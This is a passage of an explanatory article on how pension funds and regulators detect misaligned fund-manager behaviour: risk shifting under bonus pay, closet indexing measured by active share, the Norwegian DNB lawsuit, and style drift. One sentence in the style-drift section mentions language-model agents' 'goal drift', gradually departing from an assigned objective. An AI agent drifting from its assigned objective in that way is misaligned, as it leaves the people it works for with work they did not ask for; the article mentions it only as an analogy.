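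Trailing funds also cut their volatility, by 0.337 points, which neither the model nor the usual tournament explanation predicts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the managers of these funds feared dismissal, which can lead managers to stay close to the benchmark. Chevalier and Ellison, in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, did find that younger managers depart less from their peers. Chen and colleagues also cite Chen and Pennacchi's finding that trailing funds raise their tracking error but not necessarily their total risk, as a manager whose pay depends on excess return would.

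### Bonuses for individual managers

The tournament studies are mainly about the fee that investors pay to the fund company. The person who chooses the shares is usually an employee with a separate contract, which the law on symmetric fees does not cover. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that more than 98% of US mutual fund managers have variable pay. This pay usually depends on performance against a benchmark, in which case a manager who trails the benchmark loses the bonus but pays no penalty.

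Such a bonus gives the manager the strongest mid-year incentive to take more risk when the fund is close to its benchmark. Suppose a manager gets a share of any excess return for the year and can double tracking error over the remaining months from 3 points to 6. If the fund is level with its benchmark, doubling tracking error raises the expected excess return that counts towards the bonus by 1.2 points. If the fund is 10 points ahead or behind, the increase is only about 0.12 points, because the bonus is already almost certain or almost out of reach.

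Lee and colleagues tested this prediction on 3,265 US share funds between 2000 and 2013 and found that managers raised risk most when their funds were close to the benchmark at mid-year. Funds whose managers had no performance-based pay didn't show this pattern, even when the researchers compared funds with similar characteristics. The effect also disappeared when the researchers compared funds with randomly chosen benchmarks instead of their own. Managers who owned more of their own fund shifted risk less. Managers with disastrous results also added risk, presumably because they expected to lose their jobs anyway.

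This is better evidence that pay causes risk taking than the tournament studies provide, because it ties the behaviour to the terms of the contract. But funds choose those terms, and matching funds on visible characteristics cannot rule out every other difference between them.

The cost to investors is less certain. Huang and colleagues compared the volatility of 2,335 funds' latest holdings with that of the funds' actual returns over the same past 36 months, so that changes in the market would not be mistaken for changes in the portfolio. Funds that had raised risk most later earned an abnormal return of −2.6% a year, against −0.7% for funds with stable risk. The underperformance came mainly from concentrated bets on particular shares or industries, and much less from holding less cash or more shares that move strongly with the market.

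Funds with more to gain from inflows, such as young funds and those with high fees, were more likely to raise risk and did especially badly afterwards. This is consistent with an incentive problem, but less able managers may also be more likely to change their risk. Lee and colleagues used the same method to estimate that risk shifting tied to managers' contracts costs investors about $26 billion a year, so the same doubt applies to their estimate.

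A pension fund with a separate account can see a jump in risk in October and ask about it, while a mutual fund's investors may find out months later. The pension fund can also drop the annual bonus, which makes the calendar year matter to the manager.

### Pay set against peers or an index

A performance fee also needs a benchmark. Evans, Gómez, Ma and Tang collected the pay terms of managers at 1,043 US share funds from 2006 to 2012 for *Peer versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers*. The bonus depended only on an index at 29% of the funds, only on the results of similar funds at 21%, and on both at the other 50%.

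Their model gives a reason to base managers' pay on performance relative to peers rather than an index. Admati and Pfleiderer argue that managers paid against an index can cancel out a higher rate of pay because they know what the index contains. Managers paid against peers cannot cancel it out completely, because their peers' portfolios depend on private research and cannot be copied exactly. The model therefore predicts that using peers leads to more effort, a higher tracking error and higher pay to compensate for the extra risk.

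The data fit these predictions. Funds that tied managers' pay to performance against peers had a higher tracking error and a higher active share (the fraction of a portfolio that differs from its benchmark). Before fees, they outperformed funds that tied pay to performance against an index by 0.78 percentage points a year relative to their stated benchmarks, or by 0.50 points after adjusting for exposure to four common sources of return. Their advisory fees were only 0.06 points higher, and they still did better after costs.

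An owner should be careful about copying the companies that pay managers against peers. Companies that sell directly to investors, or to more sophisticated investors, were more likely to pay this way, and investors in their funds reacted more strongly to results. Pressure from these clients could explain some of the extra effort. In the model, the advantage of paying against peers also depends on some managers being paid against an index. If every manager were paid against peers, they would all hold the same portfolio, and each could cancel out the incentive again.

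## Checking for benchmark hugging and closet indexing

A badly designed fee can lead a manager to take too much risk, but a manager who mainly wants to keep the client may take too little, holding a portfolio so close to the benchmark that it has almost no chance of outperforming. An owner can easily miss this, because the returns are never far from the benchmark's and the manager stays within every limit.

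Benchmark hugging means holding a portfolio close to the benchmark to avoid the risk of falling behind it. Closet indexing is benchmark hugging by a manager who claims to manage actively and charges for it. An index fund may hold the same shares, but its clients know it copies the index, and they pay much less. If the Japanese firm copied its index after promising to research companies, the pension fund would pay $3 million a year for a portfolio that an index fund charging 0.1% would supply for $500,000.

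A portfolio can also stay close to its benchmark because the owner wants it to. Norway's sovereign wealth fund stays close because the finance ministry limits its tracking error, and Norges Bank publishes the results, so this is not closet indexing.

### Why managers hug the benchmark

A manager who holds the benchmark takes no risk relative to it, and relative results often decide who keeps a mandate. Suppose the Japanese firm is skilled enough to expect 0.3 points of excess return for every point of tracking error. The pension fund will dismiss it after any year in which it trails the index by more than 3 points. If excess returns follow a bell curve, the firm faces these choices.

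| Tracking error | Expected excess return | Chance of dismissal each year | Chance of lasting five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 1.8 points | 21% | 30% |
| 2 points | 0.6 points | 4% | 83% |
| 1 point | 0.3 points | 0.05% | 99.8% |

Cutting tracking error from 6 points to 2 costs the pension fund an average of $6 million a year. The firm loses only about $36,000 a year in fees on that money, and it becomes far more likely to keep its $3 million fee.

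Cremers and Curtis, in *Do Mutual Fund Investors Get What They Pay For?*, suggest other reasons, though they call them speculation. Copying the index saves money on research. Large funds also struggle to find enough good investments, since one with room for only $10 million would make up a tenth of a $100 million fund but a thousandth of a $10 billion fund. Managers of large funds may also care more about keeping clients than about winning new ones. A manager may stay near the index for a while because nothing looks cheap, but Cremers and Curtis find that explanation less plausible when the fund stays there year after year.

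Petajisto (2013), in *Active Share and Mutual Fund Performance*, found that US funds stayed closer to their benchmarks when returns varied more across shares, and after the market had done badly. Limits on tracking error can produce the first pattern, since a manager close to the limit has to cut active positions when that variation increases. Petajisto also suggests that a 1998 rule requiring US mutual funds to disclose a benchmark may have encouraged hugging by drawing managers' as well as investors' attention to it.

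A manager can do all of this without breaching the mandate. A portfolio that copies the Japanese index holds only shares listed in Japan, involves no borrowing and, if no company exceeds 4% of the index, stays within the cap on each holding. Its tracking error is close to zero, so it is below any ceiling the mandate sets. Limits on a manager, like limits on an AI agent, rule out certain actions but don't require any effort.

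### Measuring the difference with active share

The finance researchers Martijn Cremers and Antti Petajisto proposed active share in 2009 to measure how much of a portfolio differs from its benchmark:

active share = ½ × Σ |portfolio weight − benchmark weight|

The sum covers every asset in either the portfolio or the benchmark. Here is an example with four companies.

| Company | Benchmark | Portfolio | Absolute difference | Overlap |
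|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 10 | 30 |
| B | 30% | 0% | 30 | 0 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 0 | 20 |
| D | 10% | 50% | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 80 | 60 |

Half of 80 is 40, so active share is 40%. The formula halves the total because each departure is counted twice, once as the extra 40 points in company D and again as the 40 points taken from companies A and B. Cremers (2016), in *Active Share and the Three Pillars of Active Management*, gives a simpler version, which is 100% minus the overlap, or here 100% minus 60%. Company C cannot affect the excess return because the portfolio and the benchmark hold it in the same proportion.

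Active share measures how far a fund's holdings depart from its benchmark, while tracking error also depends on whether those departures tend to pay off or fail together. For example, a fund might start with an index of 50 equally weighted companies and replace 30 of them with 30 outside companies from the same industries, for an active share of 60%. If company-specific returns have a volatility of 30% and are unrelated to each other, the fund's tracking error is about 4.6 points (2% × 30% × √60). Another fund might copy the index but move 20% of its money from other industries into technology shares. Its active share is only 20%, but its tracking error is 5 points if the gap between the returns on technology and other shares has a volatility of 25 points.

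An owner therefore learns more from the two measures together. Petajisto gives these examples from 2009.

| Kind of management | Example | Active share | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified stock picking | FMI Large Cap, with 24 companies | 95% | 5.4 points |
| Concentrated stock picking | Sequoia, with 22 companies | 97% | 14.1 points |
| Bets on industries or other broad factors | GMO Quality | 65% | 12.9 points |
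| Possible closet indexing | RiverSource Disciplined Equity, with 276 companies | 44% | 3.1 points |

Researchers usually treat an active share below 60% as a sign of closet indexing. Roughly half of an index, by value, does worse than the index as a whole, so a manager whose portfolio overlaps with more than half of it must own some shares that nobody could expect to beat the index, presumably to stay close to it. This reasoning suggests a minimum of 50%, and Cremers and Curtis acknowledge that the other 10 points are more subjective.

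The cutoff does not suit every benchmark. Suppose the Japanese firm picks 100 companies at random from its index of 1,000 and puts 1% in each. If each makes up 0.1% of the index, the overlap is 10% and the active share is 90%, though the firm has done no research. In bonds, even a fund that openly tracks its index can have an active share not far below 60%, because many of the bonds in an index hardly trade. In *Is the Conventional Wisdom on Active Management Wrong?*, a 2025 Rational Reminder podcast interview, Cremers says the median bond index fund in his research has an active share of 55%, compared with about 2% for stock index funds.

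An owner might respond to hugging by setting a minimum active share, but a manager can meet the minimum while still tracking the benchmark closely. Moving 5% of the portfolio from one large bank's stock to that of another with similar prospects can raise active share by up to 5 percentage points while adding very little to tracking error. A minimum would also force a manager with no good ideas to depart from the benchmark.

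### The price of the active part

A manager charges the full fee on all the money, including the part that matches the index. Cremers and Curtis work out what the client pays for the rest:

active fee = [fee − (1 − active share) × index fund's fee] / active share

Suppose a manager charges 1.00% and has an active share of 40%, and an index fund charges 0.10%. The active fee is (1.00% − 0.60 × 0.10%) / 0.40, or 2.35%. On a $500 million portfolio, the client pays $5 million. The $300 million that matches the index would cost $300,000 in an index fund, so the other $4.7 million pays for managing $200 million. The active part has to beat the index by 2.25 points a year for the client to match the index fund's return after fees. With an active share of 80%, the active fee would be about 1.2%, and with 20% it would be 4.6%.

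The calculation values the part of the portfolio that overlaps with the index at the price of an index fund. This may be unfair to a manager who studied a company carefully before deciding to hold it at its index weight, because no one can tell from the holdings alone whether the manager did that work.

Active share can change a lot without clients being able to tell, as it did at Fidelity Magellan, once the largest US mutual fund. Magellan's active share was above 90% in Peter Lynch's early years as manager. Within two years of Robert Stansky taking over in June 1996, it had fallen by more than 30 points to 40%, and it later settled at 33% to 35%. Petajisto calls this a conscious decision to become a closet indexer, which Stansky denied. The fund's size does not explain the fall, because active share had risen from 62% to 76% under the previous manager while assets grew from $20 billion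 to $55 billion.

Under Stansky, Magellan trailed the S&P 500 index by about 1 percentage point a year, roughly equal to its fees and expenses. Its fee was 0.75% at the end of 2001, but Cremers and Curtis put the active fee at 1.95%. When Harry Lange replaced Stansky in 2005, active share jumped to 66% within three months. Yet the 2002 and 2007 prospectuses described the fund's strategy in almost the same words.

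An owner can also end up with an expensive index fund even if all its managers are active. Suppose an index contains four companies of equal size. One manager splits $250 million between companies A and B, and another splits $250 million between C and D. Each has an active share of 50%, but their combined holdings match the index exactly. If each charges 0.6% a year, the owner pays $3 million a year for a portfolio with an active share of zero. Owners that hire several firms for one asset class therefore need to calculate active share for the combined portfolio as well as for each firm.

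### How common closet indexing is

The main evidence comes from studies of mutual funds. Petajisto studied US funds. *Indexing and Active Fund Management*, by Cremers, Ferreira and colleagues, covers funds in 32 countries. *Closet indexing indicators and investor outcomes* (Danieli, Harris and Pichini, 2020), a working paper from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), covers funds based in the EU.

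| Study | Funds | Sign of closet indexing | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petajisto | 2,740 US share funds, 1980–2009 | Active share of 20–60% | About a third of assets at the end of 2009 |
| Cremers and colleagues | Share funds in 32 countries, 2002–2010 | Active share below 60% | About 20% of assets |
| Cremers and Curtis | US share funds, to about 2015 | Active share below 60% | More than 10% of assets |
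| Danieli and colleagues | 3,206 EU share funds, 2010–2018 | Returns that closely follow the benchmark's | Almost 11% of funds in 2018 |

These figures do not form a trend, because the studies differ in samples and methods. For instance, Petajisto preferred the benchmark named in each fund's prospectus, while Cremers and colleagues used one that a data company assigned. National differences are also large. Cremers and Curtis report that closet indexers held 56% of fund assets in Sweden and 58% in Poland.

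More recent evidence is limited. Cremers told Rational Reminder that closet indexing in US share funds has become less common since 2003, but he gave no current percentage. The average active share has continued to fall, and more funds now have an active share of 60% to 70%. Some managers may have raised their active share just enough to clear the usual cutoff, but the interview includes no test of that explanation.

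None of these studies covers separate mandates for pension funds and other institutions. These clients can see the manager's holdings and negotiate the fee, which should make closet indexing harder. But they also dismiss managers for poor results, which gives managers a reason to hug the benchmark. The closest evidence is Jame's finding that limits on tracking error reduced the performance of US pension funds' trades, but it concerns limits that clients imposed, not managers who misled them.

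### What closet indexing costs investors

Petajisto sorted funds by active share and then by tracking error. He classed as closet indexers the 20% of funds with the lowest active share, excluding those with the highest tracking error. The table shows average returns relative to the benchmark, in percentage points a year, for 1990–2009.

| Group | Active share | Tracking error | Before costs | After costs |
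|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified stock pickers | 97% | 8.5 | 2.61 | 1.26 |
| Concentrated stock pickers | 98% | 15.8 | 1.64 | −0.25 |
| Moderately active | 83% | 5.9 | 0.82 | −0.52 |
| Bets on broad factors | 79% | 10.4 | 0.06 | −1.28 |
| Closet indexers | 59% | 3.5 | 0.44 | −0.91 |

Closet indexers charged an average of 1.05% a year and trailed their benchmarks by almost that much. The statistical evidence for this shortfall is strong, but the gain for diversified stock pickers is only marginally significant.

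Danieli and colleagues relied mainly on returns, because European funds do not have to report active share. They flagged a fund if its tracking error was below 3 points, its beta was between 0.95 and 1.05, and the benchmark explained more than 95% of the variation in its returns. Active share was about 13 to 18 points lower in flagged funds than in other funds, which suggests that the test picks out roughly the right funds.

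After costs and an adjustment for market risk, the flagged funds returned 0.9 to 1.1 percentage points a year less than other active funds, and they were only 0.06 to 0.08 points cheaper. In 2018, the average active fund in the EU cost 1.42% a year and the average index fund about 0.3%, so closet indexers passed on very little of what they saved on research.

The result comes from comparing different funds. When the researchers followed the same funds over time and allowed for other influences, the link between their combined test and performance was no longer statistically significant. Closet indexers may therefore do worse partly because less able managers run them, not because staying close to the index itself lowers returns.

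### Competition from cheap index funds

Cremers and colleagues found that closet indexers cost investors an average of 1.64% a year, almost as much as truly active funds, at 1.66%. Competition from cheap index funds put some pressure on active funds to lower their fees and differ more from their benchmarks. Where index funds charged half a percentage point less, active funds charged 0.16 points less and tended to have a slightly higher active share.

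That pattern alone does not prove that index funds caused the change, because an active market for funds might produce both. The researchers looked at countries that passed pension laws giving savers easier access to cheap funds. In these countries, index funds' average market share rose from 5.5% three years before the law to about 9% three years after it. Active funds there raised their active share by about 1.3 to 2 percentage points after the law and cut their costs by 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points, compared with funds in countries that passed no such law that year. The two groups had not been diverging before the laws passed.

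This is reasonably good evidence that competition helps, but the effects are small. A 2-point rise would still leave a fund with an active share of 50% well below the usual cutoff.

### Does active share predict returns?

Petajisto's results led some investors to look for managers with a high active share. Frazzini, Friedman and Pomorski (2016), in *Deactivating Active Share*, objected that the measure mostly reflects the choice of benchmark. They reanalysed Cremers and Petajisto's data and found that active share was related to the benchmarks' returns but did not predict the funds' own returns.

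Suppose every fund returns 8% in a year when an index of small companies returns 7% and an index of large companies returns 9%. Small-company funds, which usually have a high active share, all beat their benchmark by 1 percentage point. Large-company funds, which usually have a lower active share, all trail theirs by 1 point. Active share then seems to predict success, even though every fund earned the same return. Frazzini and colleagues found that, within individual benchmarks, a higher active share was as likely to go with worse performance as with better.

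Petajisto had already tried grouping funds by whether they invest in large, medium-sized or small companies and ranking them within each group. His diversified stock pickers still beat their benchmarks after fees, but by 0.89 points a year instead of 1.26. He also replied to the criticism in *Author Response to “Deactivating Active Share”* (2016).

Cremers agrees that the kind of company matters a great deal. In the podcast interview, he objected that ranking funds within each group weakens the results, because it puts some large-company funds in the "high" category when their active share is not very high. He also said that the critics' own figures still show poor returns for funds with a low active share.

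But Cremers conceded the main point, that funds with a high active share have not beaten their benchmarks on average in recent decades. He now defends narrower claims, for example that funds with both a high active share and a good record tend to keep doing well. *Patient Capital Outperformance* (Cremers and Pareek, 2015) found that among portfolios with a high active share, only those that held their stocks for more than two years on average outperformed, by over 2% a year.

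Both sides have commercial ties. Frazzini and his co-authors worked at the investment firm AQR, and Cremers and Curtis describe one of AQR's funds as a plausible closet indexer. Cremers is a director of one active management firm and advises another.

For an asset owner, the relevant comparison is between managers with the same benchmark. The pension fund has already chosen its Japanese index and is now choosing among firms that all invest in small Japanese companies. The evidence gives it little reason to prefer a firm with an active share of 95% to one with 85%. *Deactivating Active Share* therefore weakens the case for using active share to pick managers, but not for using it to check whether a manager is doing what the client pays for, since a portfolio that matches the index cannot beat it.

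### The case against DNB

Norway's courts had to decide what a closet indexer owes its clients. DNB, the country's largest bank, ran three share funds whose investors paid for active management. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2020), DNB promised in the prospectus to seek the highest possible return relative to an Oslo Stock Exchange index. Simmons & Simmons' *Norwegian Court of Appeal reduces active management fee* explains that this meant a return above the benchmark.

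Norway's financial regulator criticised DNB's fees in 2015. The Norwegian Consumer Council, a state body, commissioned an analysis from Petter Bjerksund and Trond Døskeland, who later co-wrote the 2025 review of Norway's sovereign fund. They used data from a long period because one year of low activity would prove little. The council reports their view that if a fund shows little active management over such a period, the customer has not received the service. The council then sued on behalf of about 180,000 investors, claiming that DNB had not managed the funds as their prospectuses, articles of association and key information required (Norwegian Consumer Council, 2016).

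The council demanded NOK 690 million, according to NewsinEnglish.no's *Consumer group appeals DNB’s court victory* (2018). The law firm BAHR's article *Norwegian supreme court awards management fee reduction to investors in «closet indexer»* reports that DNB won in the city court in January 2018 and lost on appeal. The Supreme Court of Norway (2020) upheld the investors' claim on 27 February 2020.

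The fund's objective set no minimum distance from the index. According to the court's summary, *Non-compliant management of securities funds* (2020), the court interpreted the fund rules and other information given to investors, then compared the management investors could legitimately expect with what they had received. A fund that had promised less might therefore have been free to hold the same portfolio.

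The investors received about NOK 350 million, an average of about NOK 1,900 each and roughly half of what the council had demanded. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2020) describes the sum as an estimate of the excess fees they paid from 2010 to 2014. Compensating them for lost returns would have been harder, because the court would have had to estimate what a truly active manager would have earned, and that manager might have done worse than the index.

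Unilever's pension fund sued Mercury for straying too far from its benchmark, while DNB's investors complained that their manager had stayed too close. Both disputes were about how much risk the manager had agreed to take, which neither set of documents stated clearly.

### How regulators look for closet indexers

European regulators had begun to act before the Supreme Court ruled. ESMA issued a public statement on potential closet indexing in 2016, and the Central Bank of Ireland published a review of the practice in June 2019. Cremers and Curtis report that Sweden opened an investigation under a Supreme Court judge after a shareholder group brought a class action.

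ESMA and national regulators use measures such as active share and tracking error to choose which funds to investigate, then examine those funds individually. The individual review matters because a fund can cross a cutoff without changing its approach. Danieli and colleagues found that more than 70% of funds kept the same status throughout their nine years of data, but 6.5% changed it at least three times. They suspect that most of these funds were close to a cutoff, so a change in market conditions could move them across it.

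In the United States, Cremers and Curtis found only a handful of legal claims that mentioned closet indexing. They argue that lawsuits can reach only the worst cases, and want the Securities and Exchange Commission to make funds disclose their active share and active fee.

A pension fund with a separate account can calculate active share and tracking error from the holdings it already receives, without waiting for such a rule. It can also state in the mandate the range it expects for each. A manager who stays below those ranges for several years then has to explain why, or accept a lower fee.

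## Checking for style drift

A manager can have a high active share and still hold the wrong kind of investment. The Japanese firm could reach 90% by choosing carefully among small companies, or by selling them and buying large ones outside the index. The second case is style drift, in which a portfolio moves away from the kind of investment the owner hired the manager to make. (Researchers who study language-model agents call it goal drift when an agent gradually departs from its assigned objective.) The mandate permits any share listed in Japan, so the firm could drift a long way without breaking a rule.

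### Three causes of drift

Suppose the firm puts 1% of the portfolio into a small maker of factory robots. The share price triples while the rest of the portfolio stays flat. The holding is now 2.9% of the portfolio and the company is no longer small, so the portfolio has drifted through price changes alone.

If the firm then sells shares in some small companies to buy shares in other large manufacturers, its trades add to the drift. The third cause is a change in the index. At its next review, the index provider may remove the robot maker, which would leave the firm with a holding outside its benchmark even if the portfolio did not change that day.

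*Style Drift in Mutual Funds* (Sha and Osterrieder, 2026), a draft survey of 91 papers, separates intentional from unintentional drift and classes drift caused by price changes as unintentional. But a firm that holds on to its rising stocks for five years has also made a decision. The difference is that this firm would have to pay trading costs to return to its mandate, whereas a firm that buys shares in large companies pays them to move away from its mandate.

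### Two ways of detecting it

An owner can infer a portfolio's style from its returns or measure it from its holdings. The first method, which the economist William Sharpe developed, fits this equation:

r = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ + ε

Here r is the portfolio's monthly return, each R is the return on a style index, such as an index of small companies, and ε is the part the indices do not explain. The owner chooses the weights w that make ε as small as possible, usually requiring them to be non-negative and add up to 1. If the weight on large companies rises over time, the portfolio has probably drifted towards them.

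The second method gives each holding a score for size or valuation and takes the weighted average.

| | Regressing returns | Scoring holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Monthly returns on the portfolio and several style indices, often for three years | Every holding and its weight, with each company's size and valuation |
| Delay | Many months, because old returns stay in the calculation | Up to a month under the Japanese mandate; for US mutual funds, up to 60 days after each quarter |
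| False alarms | Small companies whose shares happen to move like large ones | Companies near a boundary that cross it after a small price change |
| What it can miss | Brief changes of style | Derivatives, short positions and trades reversed between reports |

The delay in the first method can be serious. If the Japanese firm moved half its portfolio into large companies in a single day, a 36-month calculation run a year later would cover 24 months of the old portfolio and 12 of the new one, so it would put the weight on large companies at about 17% instead of 50%.

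Even that reading would be weak evidence of drift. Suppose the firm's choice of companies produces a tracking error of 6 points, and the gap between the returns on large and small companies has a volatility of 10 points. The estimated weight then has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a firm that had invested only in small companies would still produce a reading of 17% or more about one time in 20.

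Holdings are more direct evidence, but managers know when they have to report them and can tidy up the portfolio beforehand. They may also mislabel them. Chen, Cohen and Gurun (2019), in *Don't Take Their Word For It*, found that bond fund managers did this and that it affected how much money investors put in. An owner should therefore do its own scoring of the securities instead of accepting the manager's labels.

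### Separating trades from price changes

Wermers (2012), in *A Matter of Style*, used holdings to separate active drift, which comes from the manager's trades, from passive drift, which would have happened without those trades. He ranked companies each June and scored each from 1 to 5. On size, the smallest fifth of companies score 1 and the largest fifth score 5. Here is how the calculation might look for the Japanese firm over a year.

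| Holdings | Size score | Value at start | Value at end without trades | Actual value at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 1, rising to 3 | $100m | $200m | $200m |
| Other very small companies | 1 | $200m | $200m | $80m |
| Slightly larger companies | 2 | $200m | $200m | $200m |
| New purchases | 4 | – | – | $120m |
| Average score | | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

passive drift = score without trades − score at start = 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6

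active drift = actual score at end − score without trades = 2.6 − 2.0 = 0.6

Total drift is the sum, 1.2. If the firm had instead sold $180 million of its winners and bought companies with a score of 1, active drift would have been −0.6 and total drift zero.

This calculation compares the portfolio with its own past, so the owner also has to score the index to detect a change in the benchmark. If a review lowers the index's average from 1.5 to 1.3, the gap between portfolio and index widens by another 0.2.

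### Which US funds drifted, and what they earned

Wermers's database covered 2,892 US share funds between 1985 and 2000, and some of his results go back to the 1970s. He scored holdings on size, valuation (the ratio of a company's book value to its market value) and momentum (the share's return over the previous year).

Funds' momentum scores drifted most. Price changes shifted the average fund's momentum score by about 0.5 a year and trades shifted it by almost 0.4, so trading accounted for a little under half of the gross movement. Passive drift was only about 0.1 for size and 0.15 for valuation. These figures ignore the direction of each fund's drift, so they don't add up to total drift.

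Managers did little to control drift. Total drift was only slightly lower than passive drift in momentum, and it was higher in size and valuation. If managers had traded mainly to restore their style, total drift would have been well below passive drift. But an owner who hired a firm to hold small companies may not regard a change in momentum as drift, since any share that has just risen sharply has high momentum.

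Small funds drifted more than large ones, and growth funds more than income funds. The fifth of funds with the most active drift had average assets of $421 million, compared with $1.3 billion for the fifth with the least, and traded about four times as much. Managers of the high-drift funds also had better career records in picking shares. Fund companies replaced managers in both groups at about the same rate, just under 2% a year, so drifting did not seem to endanger managers' jobs.

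Wermers then measured how well each group picked shares in the following year, comparing each share with others of similar size, valuation and momentum. The last column shows the results after both kinds of cost. All figures are in percent per year.

| Active drift | Result before costs | Trading costs | Fund expenses | Result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 3.23 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
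| Top fifth | 1.80 | 1.18 | 1.06 | −0.44 |
| Second fifth | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.92 | −1.07 |
| Middle fifth | −0.07 | 0.65 | 0.86 | −1.58 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.82 | −0.36 |
| Bottom fifth | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.67 | −0.29 |

Only the top tenth, about 66 funds a year, came out ahead after costs. The top fifth as a whole did slightly worse than the bottom fifth. These results are better evidence for Wermers's cautious conclusion, that controlling drift does not necessarily improve performance, than for a general claim that drift improves it.

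Moving between styles earned almost nothing by itself. Wermers estimated that holding the right style at the right time added 0.035% a year for active drift and 0.028% for passive drift. The best drifters therefore gained their advantage by picking good shares within each style. They may have been skilled managers who were willing to buy shares of any style.

An earlier study by Brown and Harlow, which Wermers cites, found that funds with a consistent style did better. It inferred style from returns, and Wermers attributes the difference from his own results to his use of holdings, which measure style more precisely.

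### Small-company funds that buy larger companies

Cao, Iliev and Velthuis studied the case closest to the Japanese mandate in *Style drift* (2017). Their sample was 615 US small-company funds between January 1995 and March 2010, according to Szudejko's summary for CFA Institute, *Style Drift* (2017). On average, the funds had 27% of their money in medium-sized and large companies, and the top tenth had more than 60%.

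US rules require a fund to keep at least 80% of its assets in the kind of investment its name suggests. According to Szudejko, the average small-company fund had more than 20% of its assets outside small companies every year from 2000. Wermers notes that the rule leaves a good deal of room for interpretation, so this does not prove that most funds broke it.

Larger and older funds strayed further. This does not necessarily contradict Wermers's finding about small funds, because the two studies measured different things. Wermers measured how much a portfolio's style changed in a year, while Cao and his co-authors measured how much of it lay outside the stated style. A large fund that keeps 27% in larger companies year after year has strayed from its stated style but shows no drift on Wermers's measure. An owner therefore has to compare the portfolio with the mandate as well as with last year's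 portfolio.

The funds that invested most in larger companies exposed investors to risks they did not expect and earned no higher risk-adjusted returns over the whole period. Cao and colleagues found, however, that these funds beat their peers by 3% a year from January 2003 to March 2010. An owner who looked only at those years might have concluded that the drift showed skill.

### Breach of the plan or use of skill

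Style drift can upset the owner's overall plan. If the Japanese firm put 27% of its $500 million into large companies, the pension fund would have $135 million less in small companies than it intended, and it might already hold the same large companies through another manager. If large companies then returned 8 percentage points less than small ones, the drift would cost the pension fund $10.8 million.

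However, a firm that has studied the robot maker for ten years may know it better than any large-company manager does. If the firm had to sell as soon as the company left the index, the pension fund would pay trading costs and lose the benefit of that knowledge. A narrow mandate already rules out some opportunities, and a rule against drift can also penalise a manager for choosing a company that grows.

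Much of the harm to the plan comes from not knowing about the drift. If the firm reports that it now has $135 million in large companies, the pension fund can move $135 million from its large-company manager to another small-company manager. It can't do that if it learns of the drift two years later. In a comment to Reuters (reproduced in NYU Stern's *Prof. Marcin Kacperczyk on small-cap mutual funds*), finance professor Marcin Kacperczyk called heavy drift "a big red flag" about what else a manager might be doing. He accepted, though, that some managers end up in large companies because small ones are temporarily hard to trade.

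Research has not settled which explanation is more common. Sha and Osterrieder's survey describes the evidence on performance as contested, and only two of its 91 papers deal directly with governance or regulation. One paper, *Monitoring Style Drift* (2011), linked drift in 435 share funds to the quality of their stewardship, but found that managers' pay and their stakes in the fund had opposing effects. Most of this work concerns mutual funds, not separate mandates like the Japanese firm's.

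### Telling the two apart in a single mandate

A pension fund that sees the firm's holdings each month can start by comparing the firm's investments in large companies with a large-company index. Suppose the firm's $135 million in large companies returns 9% in a year when the large-company index returns 10% and the small-company index returns 6%.

| Source of gain | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
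| Holding large companies instead of small ones | (10% − 6%) × $135m | $5.40m |
| Choosing among large companies | (9% − 10%) × $135m | −$1.35m |
| Apparent gain against the mandate's benchmark | (9% − 6%) × $135m | $4.05m |

Measured against the mandate's benchmark, the firm gained about $4 million, but it chose badly among large companies. It might still have been skilled at timing its move to large companies. To check, the pension fund can compare the actual portfolio with one that kept the firm's holdings from before the drift.

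One year's result could easily be luck, so the firm's records may be more useful evidence. Research notes written before the purchases, with reasons for preferring those companies to small ones, would support the claim of skill. It would also help if the firm had told the pension fund about the purchases beforehand.

The timing of style drift can suggest its cause. If a firm hired to invest in small companies started buying large ones just after new clients doubled its assets, it had probably run out of small companies it could buy without pushing up their prices. If it started after a bad year, it may have been gambling to catch up. If the drift came only from holding small companies that have since grown large, a client can instead check whether the firm would still buy them today.

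### Benchmarks that never fitted the portfolio

A portfolio can also differ from its benchmark from the start because someone chose the wrong benchmark. US mutual funds choose their own, and *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry* (Sensoy, 2009) found that almost a third of diversified, actively managed US share funds named an index that did not match their actual style. Investors still put more money into funds that beat the mismatched index, even after Sensoy controlled for better measures of performance. He concluded that funds probably chose these benchmarks to attract money.

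Sensoy relied on broad style categories and past returns, whereas Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley (2019) used holdings in *Benchmark Discrepancies and Mutual Fund Performance Evaluation*. They calculated the active share of 1,216 US funds against each of 21 indexes and treated the index with the lowest active share as the best match. They counted a mismatch if that index differed from the fund's declared benchmark by more than 60%. In an average month between 1991 and 2015, 26% of funds had a mismatch.

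Only about 22% of the funds that failed at least one of the two tests failed both. Mismatches that only the holdings test found made a fund's performance look 1.33 percentage points a year better, while those that only Sensoy's test found made no significant difference. But the holdings test also gives false alarms. The number of large mismatches jumped in 1992 and 1998 because new indexes became available for comparison, not because funds had changed what they held.

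The published version of the study covers 1,745 funds. Swedroe (2022), in *How funds change benchmarks to flatter their performance*, reports that the study's mismatched funds beat their declared benchmarks by 0.17 percentage points a year but trailed the best-matching benchmarks by 1.26. In the 2019 draft, they were 0.66 points ahead and 0.84 behind. In both versions, the declared benchmark returned about 1.5 points a year less than the better match, mostly because it carried less risk. An extra point of apparent performance from the wrong benchmark attracted as much money as 0.54 points of real improvement.

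Even two indexes of the same kind of company can have very different returns. The Russell 2000 and the S&P SmallCap 600 both cover small US companies, but Swedroe reports that from 1994 to 2021 the Russell index returned 9.5% a year and the S&P index 11.1%. A manager who copied the S&P index but named the Russell index as the benchmark would have appeared to add 1.6 percentage points a year before fees, or $8 million a year on a $500 million portfolio.

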